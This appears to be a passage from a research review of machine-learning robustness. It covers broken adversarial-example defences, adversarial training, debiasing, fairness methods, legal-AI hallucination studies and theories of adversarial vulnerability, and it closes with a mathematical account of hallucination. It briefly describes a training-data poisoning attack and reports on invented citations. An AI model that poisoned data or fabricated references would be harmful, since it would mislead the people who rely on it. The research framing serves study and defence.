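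Stopping an old attack proves very little about a defence, because even a weak defence can be built to stop any given attack. Random testing is also weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues point out in their guidelines that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. An attacker looking for that fault may find it immediately.

The three studies tested 32 defences in total. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest detection papers, and Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible paper from one conference, so neither group picked defences for looking easy to break. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences for variety and published every result. However, 32 defences are a small part of a literature with thousands of papers, and the studies left out defences with proofs.

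### Adversarial training

One of the nine defences from 2018 did about as well as its inventors had said. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had started by writing down what a resistant network should achieve:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one such change. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network is badly wrong. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the engineer adjusts the network to keep the loss small even under that change.

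Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution by starting from a random permitted change and repeatedly taking a small step that increased the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step went outside it. They then used the resulting pictures for adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had also used adversarial training in 2014, but with a much weaker attack.

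Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with large changes learned to handle only those examples and had no resistance to stronger attacks with many steps. The low error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues reported against their own one-step attack therefore probably overstated the network's robustness.

Mądry and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network correctly classified 45.8% of the altered pictures under the strongest attack they tried that had full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% and found nothing to contradict the original claims. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, now lists the method at 44.04%. The figure has changed little after years of attacks, while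 the figures for many other defences have fallen sharply.

Adversarial training is still a partial fix, since more than half of the altered pictures fooled the network. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. But adversarial training does change how the network classifies pictures, whereas obfuscated gradients only make its mistakes harder to find. It does this without a settled explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Mądry and colleagues did, however, state exactly which attacks the defence should withstand, which many other inventors of defences did not.

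RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if somebody finds a stronger attack. On its 2026 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the best network correctly classifies 73.71% of altered pictures and 93.68% of unaltered ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this network, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The runner-up scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. Four published defences on the leaderboard score below 2%, and major conferences had accepted two of them.

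The best score has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' method, mainly because researchers refined adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues used larger networks and 300 million computer-generated training pictures. They estimate that accuracy on altered pictures would level off near 90% if this approach continued. They also estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips.

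People scored only about 90% in a small study, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. It would therefore be unfair to expect a perfect score from any network. But today's networks still score far below 90%, and they do worse on harder collections of pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, RobustBench's leading network classifies 42.66% of altered pictures correctly.

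Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on these fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 networks on RobustBench with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design. Under the same kind of attack limit, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches were approximate. With exact matches alone, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, but the loss on CIFAR-10 hardly changes.

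Training also takes more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal step. If nobody is likely to attack a classifier, its owner has little reason to train it this way. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if researchers can't fully protect a classifier of tiny photographs, protecting large language models, the targets of jailbreaks, may be impractical.

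### Word vectors that kept their bias

Language programs often represent each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers, placing words with similar uses close together. The vectors also pick up stereotypes from the text used to train them. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that one popular set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias as

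bias(w) = w · (he − she)

where each word stands for its vector and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A large positive value means that the word leans towards "he", and a large negative value that it leans towards "she". Their fix adjusted the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", until the bias was zero. A second method, from 2018, trained new vectors that kept most of the gender information in a single number, which users could then drop.

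Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the bias was gone. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by their treated vectors. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words under the first fix and 85.6% under the second, compared with about 50% for guessing.

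They also trained a classifier to predict a word's original leaning from its treated vector. After training on 1,000 words, it classified 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy under the first fix and 96.5% under the second. With untreated vectors, its accuracy was just over 98%.

Both fixes worked by the measure they targeted but left the distances between most pairs of words almost unchanged. After treatment, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women. A program that sorts job applications could still learn from such clusters to favour men.

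Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, so they showed that the information was still there but not how much harm it would do. They also chose the most strongly gendered words, and a typical word's gender leaning would be harder to recover. These fixes still fit the definition of a patch, because they removed the bias only where researchers had first measured it.

### A simple fairness method against its successors

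ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a simple way to remove such differences, called *postprocessing*. It leaves the model alone and gives each group its own cut-off score. The remaining difference can be limited to any chosen value r:

| P(flagged | group a, outcome) − P(flagged | group b, outcome) | ≤ r

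The condition must hold for every pair of groups, both among people who have the outcome and among those who don't. When r is 0, the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Hundreds of later papers claimed to do better, usually by adjusting the training data or the training procedure. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested five of these newer methods. They combined them with four standard kinds of model and also included the standard models on their own, for a total of 20 variants. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys. For each dataset, they took the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and adjusted its cut-offs. At every level of r, this old method matched or beat all the others.

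Cruz and Hardt found two errors behind the earlier claims of progress. Researchers had usually required postprocessing to equalize error rates exactly, but allowed some difference in error rates for their own methods. Allowing a difference makes higher accuracy easier to reach, so the comparison favoured the new methods. The new methods had also often started from a better underlying model, and researchers credited the resulting accuracy to the fairness technique.

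Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing* to correct the second error. They took a model that had already been made fairer and chose new cut-offs purely for accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They could then apply postprocessing to those scores and compare the results at equal values of r.

Hardt co-invented the old method, so he had an interest in the outcome. But the result agrees with a 2016 theorem that adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best possible way to equalize error rates if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. Cruz and Hardt also released their code. They tested only data in tables, not images or text, and only methods with working software. Postprocessing also requires data on which group each person belongs to.

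In this case, the fix that did best changes neither the data nor the model. It doesn't show why the error rates differ or whether they should be equal. The methods it beat weren't root-cause research either, since they were more complicated ways to equalize the same error rates. Researchers appear to have spent years refining a mitigation that was already nearly as good as it could be for this kind of data.

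### *Mata v. Avianca* and the tools sold afterwards

*Mata v. Avianca* became the most famous hallucination case in 2023, after the plaintiff's lawyers submitted a filing that cited invented cases. According to the court's order, Roberto Mata had sued the airline in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York.

The lawyers made things worse by not admitting what had happened. According to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, they did not begin to tell the truth until a month and a half after the court first heard of the problem. Merken (2023), in *New York lawyers sanctioned for using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief*, reported that the judge, P. Kevin Castel, found they had acted in bad faith. Besides the $5,000 penalty, Castel ordered them to write to their client and to the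 real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He counted the publicity as a reason not to punish them more severely.

Publicity also affected how companies sold legal software. In promoting one of its AI tools, Thomson Reuters referred to "horror stories where generative AI just makes things up". Its competitor LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Both companies relied on *retrieval-augmented generation*. When a lawyer asks a question, the program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer. If the lawyer asks when a court decided a case, the model can read the date in the retrieved document instead of relying on what it learned in training.

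In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of such tools. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan in advance, so they could not adjust it after seeing the results. They checked each answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model at the time, which had no legal database to search. LexisNexis's tool did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two legal tools. The company's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

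Retrieval does little about some kinds of error. Most search programs look for similar wording, but whether a decision still applies depends on the court, the date and what later courts did with it. In a preliminary trial, LexisNexis's tool relied on a standard for judging abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The older decision is real, so a link to it would work, and LexisNexis's promise about linked citations could be literally true even when the answer is wrong.

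Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions partly to find the tools' weaknesses, so lawyers asking routine questions may have seen fewer errors. The results also come from 2024 products, and the underlying language models have improved greatly since then. Nobody appears to have published a comparable re-test of legal retrieval tools in 2026.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against large databases of publications. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as a badly formatted title, so the study counted only the increase over the rate before language models came into wide use. It estimates that the four collections it covered gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued after August, when its data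 ended.

The increase in invented references was steepest from mid-2024, well after people had started writing with ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants, which find references on the web and insert them automatically. If so, giving models access to real documents did not stop invented references from spreading. But the study has no data on which tool each author used, and the total could have risen because more people used AI, even if each tool made fewer mistakes.

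The study's results are clearer for checks made after a paper is written. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. In a sample of biology preprints later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A simple title search would have caught many of them.

### Weak fixes or weak tests?

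| Re-test | Published fixes | What was new in the re-test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial examples | Attacks aimed at the detector | 5 gave no protection, 3 a little, 2 only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defences | Ways around obfuscated gradients | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences | A separate attack for each defence | All 13 broken |
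| Gonen and Goldberg, 2019 | 2 ways of debiasing word vectors | Words' positions relative to one another | Gender leaning recovered for 86% to 97% of words |
| Cruz and Hardt, 2023 | 5 newer fairness methods | Equal leeway and equal underlying models | None beat the 2016 method |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | 3 legal research tools | Over 200 questions registered in advance | Hallucinations on 17% to 33% of questions |

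These results could mean that the fixes were bad or that the original tests were. Tramèr and colleagues blame the tests. They broke the defences with already well-known tools, and they call the problem "methodological rather than technical". They also say some of the ideas behind the defences might still have merit, but a new version would have to pass a much tougher test to prove it.

Both explanations are correct for the image defences. The tests were too weak, and most of the defences that passed them gave little or no protection. With better tests, the inventors would have discovered this themselves and might have looked for something else. The fairness methods, by contrast, did reduce the gaps in error rates, and their inventors were wrong only in thinking they had improved on the 2016 method. Retrieval also helped, but the companies that sold it had published no evidence for their much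 larger claims.

The re-tests can't show that publicity caused the weak testing, because none of them included fixes for unpublicized failures. Cruz and Hardt cite reviews that found similarly exaggerated progress in search engines, recommendation systems and image generation, where there was often no scandal to respond to. Weak comparisons therefore seem to be a general habit in machine learning. Publicity might make the habit worse by attracting more people to a problem than the field's experts can supervise.

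*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes a similar shortage. Each main conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, and there were too few qualified reviewers. Some broken defences passed review because nobody who could spot the flaw had read them. Testing a defence properly is also hard, especially for people without a background in security. And researchers have little incentive to do it, since someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

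Carlini had expected defences to have clearly improved since 2018. He saw that inventors were now at least trying to break their own work, but he worried that the defences kept failing in the same way, usually by making gradients hard to follow. The paper he wrote with Tramèr and colleagues describes more varied failures. In several of the thirteen cases, the main mistake was testing the defence with an attack that had the wrong goal, as with the detectors that an attacker needed to fool only one at a time.

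Carlini ended without deciding whether defences were improving, but he suggested that conferences should accept more papers with modest claims, such as those presenting a defence that works only against an attacker with limited access. Reviewers tended to reject these papers and ask for strong results against every kind of attacker. In his view, nearly every paper that claimed such results was wrong.

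## Experiments on why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples for about as long as they have tried to defend against them. Since 2014 they have proposed several causes and supported them with experiments, but they still don't agree on which matters most.

### How tiny changes add up

An early guess was that deep networks were so irregular that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered among normal pictures, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks behave so much like weighted sums that many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in the output.

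A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and one photograph of a dog has a total of −5. An attacker adds 0.007 to every number with a positive weight and subtracts 0.007 from every number with a negative weight. Each change raises the total by only 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007 on average, but there are a great many of them:

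150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 10.5

The total rises from −5 to about 5.5, so the classifier labels the photograph "cat". In a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the same attack would raise the total by only 784 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.05. If all the weights were equally large, random changes of the same size would typically shift the large photograph's total by only about 0.00007 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

The weights in this example are invented, but Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of 0.007 to make GoogLeNet, a leading image network at the time, misclassify a photograph. That change corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

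The clearest evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" came from a classifier that was literally a weighted sum. It distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after tailored changes that left the digits readable. The evidence for deep networks was less direct. As a digit moved further in the direction of the attack, a deep network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The paper also tested whether the quirks of individual networks were to blame. If they were, averaging many networks should have helped, but an average of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits.

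In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted" but preferred another, in which a network fits its training data too closely and places the boundary between categories at a bad angle, very near the data. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) still presents the argument from many dimensions, but only for classifiers that are weighted sums, and only as "a potential cause".

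*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation by dividing a network's possible inputs into regions where the network is exactly linear. The paper argues that if the explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the attack crossed more regions than a random change did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, since a function can change slope many times and still rise steadily, which is enough for an attack to work. The paper is more convincing when it attributes the explanation's lasting popularity to the effectiveness of the attack it inspired, since an attack can work well even if the theory behind it is incomplete.

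### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located part of the cause in the data. They define a *feature* as any number that one can compute from a picture, such as how furry it looks. If the two categories have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

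average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust when it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Some features may be useful but not robust. Normal training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use faint patterns invisible to people as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns without visibly changing the picture.

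To find out whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a network in the normal way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They gave each training photograph a new label. In one version they drew the label at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
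3. They altered each photograph slightly until the network gave it the new label. The most they allowed was equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on normal photographs with the correct labels.

A person looking at the fixed-rule training set would see thousands of cats labelled "deer" and not one correct label. Yet the new networks did far better on normal photographs than the 10% they could expect from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad categories, and got even higher accuracy:

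| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels wrong by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is more striking, although the accuracy is lower. A network that had learned what the photographs visibly show would call a normal cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. To recognize real deer, the network in the experiment must have learned "deer" from the faint changes the attack made to pictures of cats, and those patterns must also occur in normal pictures of deer.

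Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen one and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The altered pictures kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained normally on these pictures correctly classified about 22% of attacked photographs, while one trained normally on the originals classified none correctly. So normal training can produce a network with some robustness, depending on the data.

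The same experiments count against a rival explanation based on geometry. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues, studied a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions. It proved that any classifier's error rate on this dataset limits how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest mistake. Real networks came close to this limit, so their vulnerability on this dataset followed from the errors they already made. Error rate and vulnerability are less tightly linked on real photographs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network made about twice as many errors on normal photographs as a normally trained one (9.2% against 4.8%), but it classified 70.9% of attacked photographs correctly, while the normally trained network classified none correctly.

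### What the replies found

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six replies in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the wrong-label experiment from scratch. The disagreement was therefore mostly about what the result meant.

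In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack might have added faint traces of visible features, such as shapes, which the new network then learned. To check, he trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. On the random-label set it reached 23.5% accuracy, so visible features explain some of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. On the fixed-rule set it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

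*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reported a similar result without altering any photographs. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on normal photographs. A network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned (it might label a horse on a green background as a frog), and a new network can recover some of that knowledge from them. Wallace considered the result of Ilyas and colleagues a special case of this.

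If that were the whole explanation, a new network should learn something useful from any adversarial examples that fool another network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some from which it does not. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These examples fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Standard adversarial examples fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, a network trained on his examples learned only to match the visible content to the wrong names. It got 2.8% of normal photographs right, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on standard examples.

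Nakkiran found that wrong labels from a trained network aren't enough to teach a new one, so the faint changes in standard adversarial examples must contain something useful. But the result also shows that some adversarial examples are just defects of a single network.

He also built a task that, as far as he could see, had no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. A network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can still classify these pictures correctly after huge changes to them. But a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every picture after a tiny alteration, while one trained for only a single pass through the data was robust.

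In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered the replies by accepting that adversarial examples can also be bugs, which they said they had never meant to deny. They claimed that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on brittle but useful patterns. This claim is more modest than the original paper's title suggests, and the experiments support it well.

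### Superposition

The newest explanation comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. A network represents a picture internally as a list of numbers, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* is a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. If feature i is present with strength a(i) and has the direction v(i), of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

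reading of j = a(j) + the sum, over all other features i, of a(i) × (v(i) · v(j))

The sum is interference, which stays small in normal pictures because few features are present at once. But if 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of j by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 without adding any of feature j to the picture. As in the weighted sum, many small effects add up, but here the most effective changes depend on the overlaps.

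Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, might explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each feature is rarely present, so Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability generally increased with superposition, except for a dip when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. When Gorton and Lewis instead used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, the number of features per dimension fell.

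Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, which are meant to separate a network's internal activity into features. The autoencoders worked better on networks with more adversarial training, which suggests that these networks had less superposition. The strongest attack also raised the number of active features in the last part of a normal network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too.

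In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used a task whose correct answer can be calculated from the input. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each category, and the correct category is the one with the largest total. After an attack, they could recalculate the totals to check that the correct answer had not changed, which is impossible with photographs.

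One experiment varied the width of a bottleneck that the network's information had to pass through. When the bottleneck had one dimension per category, the network kept the categories separate, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When the bottleneck was narrower, the categories overlapped and attacks worked. The theory also predicts the best direction of attack from the overlaps alone. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

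Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks into image networks trained on real photographs. When the bottleneck squeezed ten categories into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted a successful attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks on the wider networks still succeeded, so they must have exploited something other than overlap in the final layer, perhaps overlap in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

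The two teams did not establish why adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that this training makes a network discard its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi made 30 features strong and robust and 70 weak and non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting tested, including two in which normal training dropped none.

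The perfect match is limited evidence because almost any pressure to save space would remove the weak features first. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network's errors were squared, so losing a weak feature added about 1/900 as much error as losing a strong one. The toy network also only reconstructs its input, so its "non-robust" features are just faint and don't help it recognize anything.

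If Elimadi is nevertheless right, some of the evidence for superposition becomes weaker. Adversarial training might make networks robust by removing brittle features, and reduce superposition only as a side effect. The results of Gorton and Lewis's adversarial training experiments are consistent with both this explanation and their own. Experiments in which researchers directly changed how much features overlap are better evidence, but most used toy networks.

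### Why researchers have not settled on one

All three explanations can explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that different networks learn roughly the same weighted sum. Ilyas and colleagues thought that they learn the same brittle patterns, and found that the types of network that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original network. Stevinson and colleagues showed in their toy task that networks with similar arrangements of features are vulnerable to the same attacks. When the data forced networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

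The explanations differ more in their other predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | Networks that behave less like weighted sums are harder to attack | Less linear networks have not generally been more robust |
| Non-robust features | A new network can learn real categories from adversarial changes | True of standard attacks, but not of the ones Nakkiran built |
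| Superposition | A network with enough room for its features is hard to attack | True in toy networks, but untested across all the layers of a real one |

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) draws two further predictions from the weighted-sum account, that every linear classifier should be vulnerable and that vulnerability should increase with the number of inputs. The linear network in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task is an exception to the first prediction. With a wide enough bottleneck, it resisted every attack, because any change large enough to alter its answer also altered the right answer. The weighted-sum account explains how many small changes can move a classifier's total so far, but not why the right answer stays the same, which also depends on how well the classifier's weights match the task.

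These explanations are also hard to compare because researchers define the causes differently. Nakkiran calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features vacuous because, by that definition, every possible dataset contains them. Stevinson and colleagues think that whether a feature is brittle depends partly on how a network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. If so, one can't count the non-robust features in a dataset without saying which network will learn from it.

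Most of the experiments show that a factor can cause adversarial examples, but not that it causes most of them. Memorized wrong labels, useful but brittle patterns and overlapping features (superposition) can each cause them, and a single photograph may be vulnerable for several of these reasons at once. Comparing their importance would require changing one while holding the others fixed in a realistic network. Gorton and Lewis say that nobody yet has a method for doing this with superposition.

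### Has any explanation improved the defences?

The weighted-sum account made adversarial training practical. The version that has lasted, by Mądry and colleagues, relies on a stronger search for harmful changes, not on a better explanation of why such changes exist. Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for networks that behaved less like weighted sums. One simple kind misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. When they tried to build more powerful networks on the same principle, every one that resisted attacks learned its training data poorly.

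Ilyas and colleagues got some robustness by changing only the data. But their accuracy under attack was about 22%, much less than the 70.9% that adversarial training achieved against the same attack, and they needed an adversarially trained network to make the data. Their explanation is more useful for understanding adversarial training itself. If it stops a network from using brittle but informative patterns, the network should lose some accuracy on normal pictures, as it does.

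The superposition account has not produced a competitive defence either, although experiments by Stevinson and colleagues may have revealed a danger in *weight decay*, a common training technique that keeps a network's weights small. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions an image network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the overlaps and the attacks' side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers warn that the technique may create vulnerabilities, but a higher correlation doesn't by itself mean that more attacks succeed.

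So far, no explanation has led to a defence that beats refined adversarial training, but one has led to a new attack. Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment with wrong labels also works in reverse: an attacker who invisibly alters a company's training pictures, but leaves every label correct, can make the trained network confuse one category with another. Knowing about this threat helps defenders, though people usually hope that research on causes will lead to better defences.

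### Public attention or curiosity?

The researchers who proposed these explanations mostly describe a scientific puzzle. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, who had helped discover the failure a year earlier, call the cause "a mystery". Gorton and Lewis work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and took up a hypothesis from that field. Elimadi, an independent researcher, set out to explain a result that Gorton and Lewis had left unexplained. None of them mentions an accident or a news story as a reason for the work, but published introductions rarely give all of a researcher's motives, and outside interest may have helped with jobs and funding.

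Ilyas and colleagues begin by noting that adversarial examples had attracted much attention while their cause remained unclear. Their paper was then discussed on social media and in reading groups, and Distill used that interest to recruit critics, some of whom spent weeks on new experiments. Publicity did draw effort towards root causes in this case, but it was publicity for a surprising explanation, and the journal had asked people to test it.

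## The mathematical explanation of hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a prominent mathematical explanation of what causes hallucination and propose a specific way to reduce it. They argue that the problem has two sources. Training a model to imitate text leads it to make some false statements, even if all of that text is true. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give more credit for guessing. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), added an experiment. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

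### From producing text to judging it

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting model produces each text x with some probability p̂(x). Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. They assume that the training text comes from a distribution p that contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

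They compare producing text with judging it. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this quiz by answering "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" if it is not. If err_iiv is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid?"), then

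err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, which is usually much smaller than |E|. Let T be the set of texts that the model would classify as valid. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model produces such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz. The first is to classify an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is to classify a valid text as an error. Such texts belong to the set B of texts that the model produces with a probability of 1/|E| or less, and they make up p(B)/2 of the quiz. The model produces texts from B with a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest must be errors. Adding the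 two cases gives the formula.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date, but the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every quiz item as an error. This misclassifies the right date, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since T is empty, δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

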